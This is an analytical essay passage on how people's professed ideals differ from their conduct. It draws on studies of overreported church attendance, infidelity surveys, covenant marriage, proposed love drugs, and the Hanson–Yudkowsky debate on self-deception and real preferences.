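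Faulty polling can inflate churchgoing figures, regardless of what people wish. In 2025 the Bible Society reported that churchgoing among 18-to-24-year-olds in the UK had risen from 4 to 16 per cent, as Fowle recounts in *Premier Christianity*. It withdrew the report after the polling firm YouGov found that its own quality checks had failed. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, this left a significant share of the answers unreliable. NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts churchgoing among 18-to-34-year-olds in Britain at 5 per cent in 2017 and 4 per cent in 2025.

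### Why people overstate their attendance

The obvious explanation is that people want to look good. The Public Religion Research Institute's *I Know What You Did Last Sunday* put identical questions to Americans by telephone and online. By telephone, 36 per cent said they attended religious services weekly and 30 per cent said they seldom or never did (Christianity Today, 2014). Online, with no interviewer, the figures were 31 and 43 per cent. Even people with no religion were more willing to admit online that they stayed away.

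This can't be the whole explanation, however. Brenner and DeLamater (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*, point out that Pew found little difference in reported attendance when it assigned people at random to a telephone interview or a web form. They think that people hear a question about what they did as a question about who they are, and answer for their "ideal self", the person they want to be. In their own experiment, students reported in a web survey that they had used campus gyms on an average of 1.74 days in the past week, but entry records showed 1.08. Some students who had not exercised said they had. These students rated exercise as more important to them than did those who admitted they hadn't exercised, and about as important as did those who really had.

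Something similar seems to happen with church attendance. When Hadaway and Marler checked individual members of a large evangelical congregation, most of the false claims of attendance came from people who said they normally went every week. People who came once a month or less tended to report truthfully that they had missed the previous Sunday. A staff member of the National Council of Churches told them that she would claim to have attended even in a week when she hadn't. She would not consider this a lie, because she thought saying no would mislead the pollster into counting her among people who don't go to church. Her answer expressed an identity she already had, so it isn't evidence that she wanted to be different.

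The most detailed evidence comes from a Fijian village of about 90 people. In *A comparison of self-report, systematic observation and third-party judgments of church attendance*, Shaver, White and colleagues (2021) recorded who came to 48 services there over eight months. The average villager attended 55 per cent of the services held while they were in the village. Villagers who said they went "every time" had a 65 per cent chance of being at any given service, and those who said "sometimes" had a 48 per cent chance. Among women with two or more children, of whom there were only nine, those who claimed to go more often went less. Shaver and colleagues suggest that these mothers may have been reporting how often they went before they had children, or how often they would go if they had none.

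If the second suggestion is right, these women do not have Lewis's kind of conflict. A mother who would gladly be in church if someone else could mind the baby already has the preference she wants, but lacks the time. Another woman might have a free morning, stay home because services bore her, and wish they didn't. Both could tell a researcher that they go every week. Over-reporting therefore shows that many people value churchgoing more than their attendance suggests, but not how many of them want different preferences.

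### Wanting to believe

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote the best-known advice for people who want to believe in God and can't. In his *Pensées*, he argued that betting on God is rational because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the chance of winning. He imagined a man who accepts this argument but still cannot believe, and told him to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came naturally.

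Pascal did not think the man could simply decide to believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody can, because to believe something is to take it to be true. If I knew that I had adopted a belief regardless of whether it was true, I could hardly go on regarding it as a belief. Pascal's indirect route avoids this difficulty, but if the man remembers that he went to mass to acquire a belief that would benefit him, he has a reason to distrust it. Pascal thought otherwise because he believed that the man's passions kept him from seeing a truth, and that religious habits would remove this obstacle. Whether the advice would cure the man or lead him to deceive himself therefore depends on whether he was biased to begin with, and an atheist and a Catholic will disagree about that.

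The gambler wants belief as a means to a reward, much like the sleepy person who wished they liked a soft drink. Someone who misses a lost childhood faith may want to believe even without expecting a reward.

Dennett's "belief in belief" is also different, since an atheist can think it good for other people to believe in God without wanting to be a believer. In *Belief in Self-Deception* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a nominally Orthodox Jewish woman who seemed to him to believe in the benefits of belief rather than in God. She told him, "I believe that people are nicer than they really are." When he asked whether people kept disappointing her as a result, she fell silent and seemed taken aback. Yudkowsky concluded that she had never managed to deceive herself about people but only believed she had, and that this belief still gave her some of the comfort, as a placebo may.

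Yudkowsky was diagnosing a stranger from one conversation, and he admits he could not imagine what it was like to be her. A commenter suggested that by "believe" she meant a warm attitude towards people, not a prediction about how they will behave. But if Yudkowsky was right, a survey would not detect the gap between her wish to believe and her actual belief, because she would sincerely report that she believed.

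Another commenter on the post described something closer to Pascal's method. Her boyfriend wanted to give up dairy for ethical reasons and had been feeling tired and low, so he decided he was allergic to it. He stopped eating it, as he had wanted to, and felt better. He now usually believes in the allergy and tells people a doctor ran blood tests, but he can still explain the whole story if he stops to think.

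### Wanting to care more

How far someone falls short of loving God as they would like depends partly on what their religion requires of their thoughts and feelings. *Religion, Self-Regulation, and Self-Control* (McCullough and Willoughby, 2009) reviews four studies which found that Christians tend to think lustful or violent thoughts can be as immoral as the acts, while Jews tend to think that a thought by itself deserves neither praise nor blame. Carter judged himself by the Christian standard. A Jewish man who keeps the Sabbath but finds it tedious may be satisfied that he has done what he should, where Lewis would have worried about his own reluctance.

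The standard also seems to rise with devotion. In one of the studies, highly religious Protestants attached more importance to controlling their thoughts than moderately religious ones did. A person who becomes more devout may therefore feel further from their ideal, even if their desires have improved. This makes the third gap hard to compare between people, since someone who reports a wide gap may have better desires than someone who reports none.

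### Religion and self-control

If religion helped people control themselves, it might narrow the first gap and perhaps the others. McCullough and Willoughby found 14 studies that measured people's religiousness and self-control at a single point in time. In 13, more religious people tended to have more self-control. The correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 means one measure accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The association held among Muslims in Indonesia and Pakistan as well as Christians in North America.

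Most of these studies asked people to rate their own self-control. People who describe an ideal self when asked about churchgoing may do the same when asked about self-control, and that alone could produce a correlation. But it probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. In the Indonesian study, teachers rated the pupils' self-control, and the correlation was still about 0.36. In a study of 17,000 American children, most of them in first grade, teachers as well as parents rated the children of frequent churchgoers as more self-controlled.

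The motive for being religious matters too. Psychologists call religiousness intrinsic when people value religion for its own sake and extrinsic when they use it for something else, such as company or status. Among Mormon students, intrinsic religiousness correlated with two measures of self-control at 0.38 and 0.32. The correlations for extrinsic religiousness were −0.19 and −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. Students with more self-control thus tended to be those who already valued religion for its own sake, but this doesn't show that gaining self-control would bring delight to someone in Lewis's position.

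The correlations also don't show that religion produces self-control. Sitting through a service already takes some self-control, and parents in Virginia reported that children with attention deficit disorder had particular trouble with religious services and family devotions. McCullough and Willoughby found five long-term studies in which traits related to self-control preceded religiousness. In one, conscientious children were somewhat more religious 19 years later. They found only one study that tested the opposite order. In that study, religious teenage girls in California became more agreeable over the next half-century, but religious boys did not, and neither group became more conscientious.

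The review includes only one experiment. Researchers flashed words at students for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. The students recognised religious words faster after words related to temptation, such as "drugs", and recognised temptation words more slowly after religious ones. This suggests that thoughts of sin bring religion to mind, but the students did not have to resist any temptation. In 2012 Kevin Rounding and colleagues reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing religious words endured an unpleasant drink for longer and were more willing to wait for money. But such priming effects have a poor replication record. In 2015 McCullough himself, with Cristina Gomes, tried to repeat a well-known finding that religious words make people more generous, and found no effect. The correlation between religion and self-control is well established,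 but the evidence that religion causes self-control is much weaker.

### Vows, congregations and strict churches

Religions also offer people ways to bind themselves. McCullough and Willoughby borrow a model in which self-regulation works like a thermostat. A person perceives what they are doing, compares it with a standard and acts to reduce any difference. This process fails when people sincerely over-report their attendance, because a man who wrongly believes he attends church every week perceives nothing to correct.

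Shaver and colleagues asked the Fijian villagers to name the most frequent churchgoers among them, and these nominations predicted attendance far better than people's accounts of themselves. The villager with the most nominations had an estimated 93 per cent chance of being at a service, compared with 47 per cent for those with none. A congregation where everyone knows everyone can act as a commitment device, because joining it makes later absences embarrassing. A monk's public vow and a couple's marriage vows work the same way, with higher penalties. Such devices would have suited the man in Paul's letter, but the young Augustine had reason to avoid them because he didn't want to change yet.

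Many religions also impose rules that seem only to burden members, such as bans on alcohol, dancing or ordinary clothes. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) why people might choose such a church. Worship is better when the other worshippers are wholehearted, so each member is tempted to enjoy everyone else's singing while putting in little effort.

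Suppose a church has ten members, and each one who commits fully adds 1 to the value of church life for all ten. Committing means giving up evenings out, which are worth 3. If everyone commits, each member gets 10. But a member who slacks while the other nine commit gets 9 from church and 3 from evenings out, for a total of 12. Each member is therefore better off slacking, and if they all do, each gets only 3. If the church can enforce a ban on evenings out, a slacker among nine committed members gets 9 and a committed member gets 10, so all of them commit. The ban also drives away anyone who values evenings out at more than 10, leaving those most willing to take part. Iannaccone recognised that a church that bans too much loses people it could have kept.

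None of the ten needs a second-order preference to accept the ban. Each may love evenings out, have no wish to love them less, and accept the ban because it binds the other nine. A member who wants to become more devout might welcome the same ban for its effect on himself, so joining a strict church doesn't show whether someone has a second-order preference.

Pope's phone data fit the theory. About one in seven of the people he classed as Latter-day Saints attended weekly, compared with roughly one in fifty Catholics. The Catholic figure is probably too low, because he counted only Sundays and Christmas and many Catholics go to mass on Saturday evening. Even a fair comparison wouldn't show how much of the difference arises because the Latter-day Saints' rules make people attend, and how much because the rules put off people who wouldn't have come anyway.

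## How far do people fall short of the marital fidelity they want?

A single lapse breaks a vow of fidelity, whereas someone who misses church one Sunday a year is still a regular churchgoer. Even so, most people who have ever married say they have never been unfaithful.

### Attitudes and conduct

In 2025, 90 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that it is morally wrong for married people to have an affair. Viewing pornography was the next most condemned of the 15 behaviours on Pew's list, at 52 per cent (Evans and Corichi, 2026, *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*). White evangelicals (94 per cent) and atheists (84 per cent) nearly agree about affairs, though they agree about little else to do with sex. When Pew asked a similar question around the world in 2013, 84 per cent of Americans but only 47 per cent of the French called affairs morally unacceptable.

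The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults that began in 1972, asks whether extramarital sex is wrong and offers four answers from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that nearly everyone has chosen one of the two strictest answers throughout the period to 2024, with a slight easing since about 2010. In 2016, 76 per cent chose "always wrong", according to WIAReport's *Study Examines Gender Differences in Attitudes and Behavior Regarding Extramarital Sex* (2018). The Institute for Family Studies reports that, among men aged 18 to 55 who have ever married, the share of Democrats choosing that answer fell from three quarters to half within a decade, while the share of Republicans stayed at four in five.

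In the same survey, 16.5 per cent of people who had ever married said in 2018 that they had had sex with someone other than their spouse while married, according to *Racial and Gender Differences in Extramarital Sex in the United States* (Djamba and Kimuna, 2020). Among those aged 25 to 54, the share was 13 per cent in 2021–22, down from 17 per cent in the 1990s, Wang reports in *Men With Prestigious Jobs Are More Likely to Cheat*. This trend is uncertain because the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to partly online answers. Dew's *Predicting Infidelity* used a separate American survey, iFidelity, which counted only sex without the spouse's knowledge and consent. *Linking gender, extramarital affairs, and HIV* covers 3,884 married or cohabiting people in rural Tanzania.

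| Survey | What people reported | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 2018 | Ever, all ages | 23% | 12% |
| General Social Survey, 2021–22 | Ever, ages 25–54 | 11% | 14% |
| iFidelity, 2019 | Ever, without the spouse's consent | 20% | 10% |
| Rural Tanzania | In the past year | 10% | 2% |

We can't tell from these figures how many people broke their own standard. If 76 per cent of people think extramarital sex is always wrong and 16 per cent have had it, everyone who has had it could be among the 24 per cent who don't think it is always wrong. Pew's disapproval figure is high enough that the groups must overlap. If 90 per cent of people who have ever married disapprove of extramarital sex and 16.5 per cent have had it, between 6.5 and 16.5 per cent disapprove of it and have had it.

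Even these people may not have broken a standard they held at the time. The surveys ask what people think of affairs now, but the affairs they report may have happened 30 years ago. A man may disapprove of affairs now because his own damaged his marriage.

Surveys that link people's views with their own conduct help a little. The Guttmacher Institute describes an analysis of 2,598 Americans interviewed in 1992 who had been married or had lived with a partner. Eleven per cent had been unfaithful, and those who disapproved of infidelity were less likely to have been. In the iFidelity survey, people who counted more than six of nine listed behaviours as cheating reported fewer affairs than those who counted fewer. Dew treats a strict definition as something people can adopt, but having an affair may instead change a person's definition, because it gives them a motive to count fewer things as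 cheating.

The figures on religion are also hard to interpret. From 1991 to 2018, 13 per cent of people who attended services at least weekly reported extramarital sex, compared with 23 per cent of those who never attended. In 2018 alone, the figures were 17 and 18 per cent. Dew found that people who considered religion important to them reported fewer affairs, but that attendance made no difference. Few weekly churchgoers can think adultery is acceptable, so the 13 per cent probably includes many people who fell short of their own ideal, along with some who became devout afterwards.

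### Hidden affairs

People underreport infidelity. In *Is America Experiencing an Infidelity Epidemic?*, Cox (2025) cites a study in which people were six times more likely to admit an affair under complete anonymity. Mark Whisman and Douglas Snyder found a gap of that size in 2007 among 4,884 married American women. About 1 per cent told an interviewer that they had been unfaithful in the past year, but about 6 per cent said so when answering on a computer.

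The true lifetime figure is probably higher than the reported one, but nobody knows by how much. Multiplying every survey figure by six would be a mistake, because the 16.5 per cent from 2018 would become 99 per cent of people who have ever married. The General Social Survey also traditionally let people answer its questions about sex on a form they filled in themselves, which should have reduced embarrassment. Smith (1992), in *A Methodological Analysis of the Sexual Behavior Questions*, found reasons for both confidence and concern in the survey's early answers, with little sign that refusals to take part had biased the results. The Tanzanian researchers' indirect estimate of lifetime affairs was about 45 per cent for both sexes, which is hard to reconcile with men reporting more than four times as many affairs as women in the past year.

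Any overcount of infidelity seems small. Lehmiller points out that the General Social Survey's question doesn't separate infidelity from open marriages, in which both spouses agree to other partners. But Dew's survey excluded sex with the spouse's consent and still found infidelity among about 20 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, close to the 2018 figures.

People also disagree about what fidelity requires. Cox reports that 88 per cent of women but 73 per cent of men count kissing someone else as cheating. A husband who kissed a colleague might truthfully say he had lived up to his ideal, while his wife would say he had not.

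### Three wishes about fidelity

A husband who says he wants to be faithful might mean that he wants not to stray, not to be tempted, or for fidelity to take no effort. Jimmy Carter said that he had not strayed but had been tempted, and this troubled him. Another man might happily notice that a colleague is attractive, as long as going home to his wife takes no effort.

Infidelity surveys measure only whether people strayed and don't show how they regarded the desire they acted on, though the circumstances offer a hint. *Non-consensual and Consensual Non-monogamy in Norway* asked 430 people who had had sex outside their current relationship about the most recent occasion. For 57 per cent the other person was a one-night stand or casual partner, and for 34 per cent it was a longer relationship. A night with a stranger may be akratic, in that the person thinks even then that they should go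 home. An affair of several months takes planning, and it is harder to believe that the person wanted their loyalty to prevail the whole time. It is possible, though, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving for years and satisfies it every time. Some respondents had their partner's consent and so may have had no conflict.

Keeping temptation out of sight may not make people want it less. In 2011 Nathan DeWall and colleagues gave people in relationships a computer task that subtly drew their attention away from attractive faces. Afterwards, they reported less satisfaction with their relationships and a more favourable view of infidelity than people whose attention had not been steered. The psychologists compared this to the appeal of forbidden fruit. The effects were brief and occurred in a laboratory, but they suggest that having no chance to look at other people is different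 from losing interest in them.

### Is it better never to feel temptation?

Aristotle thought the temperate person, who has no bad appetites, was better than the continent person, who has them and resists. Kant gave an example that supports the opposite ranking. A man whose own sorrows have deadened his sympathy still helps others out of duty, and Kant thought this showed more moral worth than helping because one enjoys it. On a Kantian view, a husband who resists temptation shows moral worth that a husband who is never tempted has no occasion to show.

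The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to reconcile the two in the 1970s by arguing that difficulty counts in a person's favour when it comes from their circumstances, but not when it comes from a flaw in their character. A poor man who returns a lost wallet despite needing the money shows great honesty. If a rich man struggles to return it, he is less honest than he should be. A woman whose husband has had dementia for ten years may be so lonely that almost anyone in her place would be tempted, so her fidelity is impressive. A newlywed who struggles not to seduce the guests at his own wedding deserves less admiration for resisting.

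It also matters why someone is never tempted. Suppose one husband takes no interest in other women because he is absorbed in his wife, and another because an antidepressant has removed his interest in sex altogether. The first man's indifference to other women is part of his love for his wife, but the second man's has nothing to do with her, and she might reasonably feel that she had gained little from it. Fidelity without temptation therefore loses its value only if the struggle was what made it valuable, and few people would compliment their spouse by saying that they struggle every day to stay faithful.

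### Marriage as a commitment device

Marriage vows, like membership of a close congregation, make later lapses embarrassing. The law also makes it harder to separate, because a couple usually have to divide a home and involve a court. That difficulty protects each spouse from the other's changes of heart as well as their own. A woman who gives up a job to raise children, for example, takes a smaller risk if her husband can't easily leave.

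From about 1970, most US states began allowing no-fault divorce, in which a spouse need not prove wrongdoing. Louisiana (1997), Arizona (1998) and Arkansas (2001) later let couples opt out by choosing a "covenant marriage". The couple have counselling before the wedding and sign a declaration that marriage is for life. In Louisiana, they also promise to seek counselling if the marriage runs into trouble. A spouse can then divorce quickly only on grounds such as adultery, a serious crime, abandonment or abuse. Otherwise the couple must live apart for two years, compared with six months for an ordinary Louisiana marriage when the law passed. Arizona also lets the couple divorce if both agree.

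Only about 1 or 2 per cent of new marriages in Louisiana were covenant marriages, and the share was no higher in the other two states that offer them. The sociologists Steven Nock, Laura Sanchez and James Wright followed several hundred newly married Louisiana couples, in covenant and standard marriages, and published the results in *Covenant Marriage* (2008). Covenant couples divorced at roughly half the rate of the others in the early years of marriage, but they were also more religious and had more traditional views of marriage, and these differences accounted for most of the gap.

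An invented example shows how selection alone can roughly halve a divorce rate. Suppose the choice of contract has no effect, and 5 per cent of devout couples and 15 per cent of other couples divorce within six years. If 80 per cent of covenant couples are devout, their divorce rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per cent. If only 20 per cent of couples with ordinary contracts are devout, theirs is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 per cent.

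So the couples who choose to make divorce harder for themselves seem to be mostly those who least need to. Couples who doubt they will stay together have more to gain from a harder divorce, but also more to fear. The restriction is also weaker than it looks, because states apply their own divorce laws and a spouse who moves to another state can usually divorce there on ordinary terms.

Covenant marriage also does little directly to promote fidelity, and it doesn't change what either spouse wants. It penalises leaving, but a husband who has an affair and stays married faces no penalty unless his wife chooses to enforce the rules. Its strongest critics worry about spouses who have good reason to leave. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2006 that when states let one spouse divorce without the other's consent, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent and domestic violence by about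 30 per cent. Covenant marriage makes an exception for abuse, but the victim has to prove the abuse.

### The proposal to use drugs

In 2008 the Oxford philosophers Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg proposed that couples might use drugs to strengthen their love. They argued that natural selection had not adapted people to 50-year marriages, since death would have ended many of our ancestors' pairings within about 15 years. They drew on the anthropologist Helen Fisher's division of love into lust, attraction and attachment, each with its own brain chemistry, and suggested that drugs could act on any of them. In a 2012 paper with Brian Earp, they argued that if such drugs became safe and effective, parents of young children may have a particular reason to use them, because divorce can harm the children.

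A drug of this kind could in principle change the desire, which a covenant marriage can't do, though this doesn't mean that any drug does. The proposal relied heavily on research with voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs in some species but not in others.

Male meadow voles, unlike male prairie voles, usually do not bond with a mate. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to carry extra copies of a gene into the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, in male meadow voles. The gene makes a receptor for the hormone vasopressin. After mating, the treated males preferred to huddle with their partner over a stranger. Males that received a different gene, or the same gene outside the ventral pallidum, showed no such preference. The groups were small, but the result fits evidence from prairie voles. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts that blocking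 vasopressin receptors before mating can prevent males from forming a preference for their partner.

The evidence on oxytocin, a related hormone, is now mixed. In earlier experiments, female prairie voles came to prefer a male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, and a drug that blocked the hormone's receptor prevented this. Then Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working receptor. Each animal lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex and could then move freely between this partner and a stranger, both tethered. The 106 voles without the receptor preferred their partners, as did 106 normal voles.

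These voles had lacked the receptor since conception, so their brains may have developed another way of bonding, which an adult given a blocking drug would not have time to do. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin that would explain it. Some of the same researchers have since found that losing the receptor does affect bonding in males. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) tested whether males preferred their partner or a stranger after five days with the partner. All ten normal males preferred their partner. Of nine males without the receptor, five preferred their partner, three preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference. Females without the receptor still preferred their partners and were more wary of strangers than normal females were. The proportions are rough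 because only nine males without the receptor were tested, but oxytocin seems to make male bonding more reliable without being necessary for it.

Even a complete account of vole bonding would leave out much of what spouses promise. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* defines a pair bond as including "preferential (but not exclusive) mating", so a vole that mates with others can still count as bonded to its partner.

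### Oxytocin and men's distance from women

In the most relevant human experiment, published in 2012, Dirk Scheele and colleagues gave 57 heterosexual men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo, then asked each man to choose a comfortable distance from an attractive female experimenter. Among men in monogamous relationships, those given oxytocin stood about 10 to 15 centimetres further away. Oxytocin had no such effect on single men, or on anyone's distance from a male experimenter. In a second task, partnered men given oxytocin were slower to approach pictures of attractive women.

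The men given oxytocin found the women just as attractive as the other men did. If the effect is real, it might help a man who wants not to stray, but not one who, like Carter, wants not to be tempted. Standing 15 centimetres further away is also weak evidence that a man would stay faithful for decades.

There are also reasons to doubt the effect. In a 2014 study by some of the same researchers, women given oxytocin stood closer to a male experimenter. That need not contradict the result in men, but it rules out the simple claim that oxytocin makes people keep their distance from potential lovers. Research on oxytocin sprays in general has a poor record. In 2016 Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young, a co-author of the 2004 vole experiment, argued that most of the human studies were too small for their positive results to be trusted. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated a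 famous experiment on oxytocin and trust with 677 men and found no overall effect.

Earp and Savulescu's book *Love Drugs* (2020) gives much of its attention to MDMA (ecstasy) taken alongside counselling. There is little evidence on how this combination affects couples. A 2020 trial by Candice Monson and colleagues involved six couples in which one partner had post-traumatic stress disorder. Their relationships improved, but the trial had no comparison group.

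### Authenticity and coercion

Many people feel that love produced by a drug would not be real love. Savulescu and his colleagues reply that all love depends on brain chemistry, and that couples already try to influence theirs with wine, holidays and candlelit dinners. They add that someone who takes a drug to keep loving their spouse is acting on their own considered values. The philosopher Sven Nyholm objected in 2015 that people who want to be loved want the attachment to come from the other person, not from a drug.

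Nyholm's objection is stronger against some uses of these drugs than others. If a drug helped a tired husband notice again what he had always liked about his wife, his love would still be a response to her. If it would have attached him just as firmly to whoever was in the room, she would have reason to feel cheated, much like the wife of the man on antidepressants. A drug might also dull a dissatisfaction that someone ought to act on. For example, a woman whose husband belittles her may need to love him less.

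In a 2013 paper, Earp and colleagues discussed "anti-love biotechnology", meaning drugs to weaken love or desire. Such drugs might help a woman leave a violent partner or a husband get over his infatuation with a coworker. They suggested that using one would be easiest to justify if the love was clearly harmful, the person wanted the treatment, it served their higher-order goals against their lower-order feelings, and they could not overcome those feelings without it.

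Those conditions exclude the worst abuses, such as the treatment of the mathematician Alan Turing. A British court convicted him of homosexual acts in 1952, and he accepted hormone injections to suppress his sex drive in order to avoid prison. Pressure between spouses would be harder to detect. If a safe fidelity drug existed, a wife might see her husband's refusal to take it as a confession, and he might take it just to avoid conflict. Pressure can also shape the higher-order goal. Without anyone forcing him, a gay man whose church and family have taught him to despise his desires may sincerely ask for a drug to remove them.

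## Are the ideals people profess what they really want?

A husband who says he wants to be faithful and then has an affair may have failed to do what he wanted. Or he may have done what he wanted, and professed fidelity because it made him look good, perhaps without realising it. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a broader version of this question in July 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might change humanity. Yudkowsky took most people at their word when they said they wanted to do good for others, but Hanson did not.

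### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2003

In *Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?* (2003), Hanson named two standard ways to work out what people really want. We can look at what makes them happy, or at what they would choose if informed. For the second test, he imagined privately giving people evidence strong enough to persuade a neutral observer, then seeing whether they chose status and power or the good of their group. He expected most to choose status.

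Yudkowsky guessed that most people would choose the good of the group, or at least feel guilty if they didn't. He thought the guilt showed which way their wishes would move if they thought things through. Hanson agreed that people would feel guilty but wasn't sure that the guilt showed how their wishes would change. Guilt can go along with a settled choice, since someone may feel bad for forty years about eating meat and never seriously consider stopping.

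Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can be "briefly informed" of something that overturns their whole view of themselves. To know what people would want after learning such a thing, we would have to work out how they would react, and then how they would judge those reactions. Hanson answered that we have seen how people behave when briefly informed but have never seen a choice of the kind Yudkowsky described.

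Hanson accepted that most people believe they want to do good, but he called this belief "relatively isolated and ineffectual" because he thought it influenced little beyond what people say and some of what others see them do. Yudkowsky pointed out that people die saving unrelated children. Hanson replied that this is rare, and rarer still when the rescuers know that they will die and that nobody will admire them for it. That is true, but few motives could pass such a test. Hardly anyone would knowingly die for a pay rise, but people still want money. Small sacrifices made in private are a fairer test of whether people want to do good.

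Hanson then asked when we would say that a company "really wants" not to pollute, if it keeps polluting and denies it in its publicity. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't speak of a company wanting anything, and that the example looked like ordinary lying. Hanson thought organisations can behave very much like self-deceived people and are easier to analyse. But his comparison leaves out any struggle to change. If the company kept buying filters that turned out not to work, and paid inspectors to report its failures, we might start to believe that it wanted to stop, just as we believe Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to.

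Yudkowsky judged what people really want by what they say when asked what kind of person they want to be. He expected them to call altruism the most important part of themselves, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. The deliberating part of a person might be weak, but he looked there to find the person he wanted to help. Hanson called this the central point of their dispute. He conceded that there is "an element of definition or choice" in naming the real preferences of a complex and contradictory person. But he wanted reasons for the choice, and thought that if Yudkowsky declared the answer by definition, there was little left to discuss.

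One reason to choose differently is that people ask the question for different purposes. An insurer predicting whether a man will smoke next year should look at how much he smokes now. His sister, wondering whether to hide his cigarettes, also needs to know whether he would thank her. Hanson's concession also applies to his own tests, because someone has to decide that a private, briefly informed choice counts for more than a considered one.

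Hanson raised the same problem about nations. People buy foreign goods and then vote to keep them out, and they talk more high-mindedly about politics than about their shopping. He asked which of these selves a government should satisfy. But voters who talk high-mindedly may still not want to know what their votes do. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022), an experiment on climate change, participants chose selfishly more often when the harm to others was hidden at first, whether they were voting or choosing individually.

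### Why people might misread their own motives

If Hanson is right, we need to explain why most people are mistaken about themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Someone who knows he is lying may look nervous, and it takes mental effort to keep the truth and the lie apart. A man who sincerely believes he went into politics to serve the public avoids both problems.

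The evidence for this theory is mixed. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014), observers overrated people who overrated their own ability at a task and underrated people who underrated it. The theory predicts this, but the same thing, such as a fluent way of talking, may have misled both the observers and the people they judged. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), people more prone to self-deception were less credible in a game that involved telling lies. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a player who has to lie in a game knows he is lying and so can't gain the advantage that sincere belief is supposed to give.

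Hanson later wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* with Kevin Simler. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, he explained why people need to hide their motives. Human groups punish those who break their rules, and many of the rules are about motives. For example, hitting someone on purpose is harder to forgive than hitting them by accident. People therefore benefit from having a respectable motive ready, and Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who explains decisions that others have made.

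Hanson usually argues for a hidden motive by pointing to behaviour that the official motive fails to explain. When he worked near Stanford University, for example, he often sat in on classes without applying or paying, and nobody minded. He thinks it would be strange for a university to give classes away like this if students went there mainly to learn. He and Simler conclude that students go mainly to show how clever and conscientious they are. They don't claim that the official motive is always false. Hanson compares it to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which is plausible only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

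*Toward Honest Ideals*, a blog post by Hanson, applies this reasoning to moral ideals. He thinks people favour their ideals more when they are talking rather than acting, when the act demands little of them, when others can see it and spread the word, and when those others matter to them. He cites research in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private. If people merely had weak wills, he argues, their lapses would be more random. The pattern looks to him like a detailed plan to be good when it benefits them, even if nobody is conscious of it. We would call a company that behaved this way cynical, even if its press officers sincerely believed what they said.

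Some items on the list prove little, because people do more of almost anything when it is easier, including things they undoubtedly want to do. The effect of an audience is stronger evidence, but it is also compatible with a sincere ideal. The Fijian villager whose neighbours notice every empty place in church may go more often because they notice, and may be glad that they do, because he wants to go and knows he is lazy. To tell him apart from a villager who goes only for show, we would need to know whether he wants the neighbours to keep watching.

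It also matters whether "for the sake of status" describes a person's motive or the evolution of that motive. Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed why Raymond Smullyan wrote his books of logic puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky said Smullyan wanted readers to understand. Hanson replied that humans evolved to do what signals high status and, when they can, to believe that they do it for nobler reasons. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, Hanson explained that he tended to have more distant causes in mind, and that being understood might well be Smullyan's conscious intention. Similarly, a generous man's ancestors may have had more children because generosity impressed people, while he gives because he wants to help. The evolutionary explanation would count against his sincerity only if he, consciously or not, adjusted his giving to who was watching.

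### Morality as a preference or a constraint

The economist Matthew Rabin distinguished two ways of caring about morality that can be indistinguishable to an observer. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), he considers a shopper who likes grapes but thinks the growers may exploit farm workers. If her morality is a preference, she dislikes harming the workers much as she would dislike a sour grape. If it is a constraint, she is really pursuing her own enjoyment but follows a rule against buying grapes when the chance of harm is too high.

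Suppose eating the grapes is worth 0.4 to the shopper, harming the workers would be worth −1 to her if she cared about it directly, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of harm. With a moral preference, she values buying the grapes at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so she buys them. With a rule against buying when the chance of harm is above 40 per cent, she also buys them, and she enjoys the full 0.4 because the rule permits it. Rabin shows that as long as her beliefs stay fixed, nobody could tell from her purchases whether she has the preference or the rule.

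Now suppose someone offers to tell her the truth for free. There is a 70 per cent chance that she will learn the grapes are harmless and enjoy them, and a 30 per cent chance that she will learn they are not and go without. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to her on either model:

- With a moral preference, she compares 0.28 with the 0.1 she gets now, and wants to know.
- With a moral constraint, she compares 0.28 with the 0.4 she gets now, and would rather not know.

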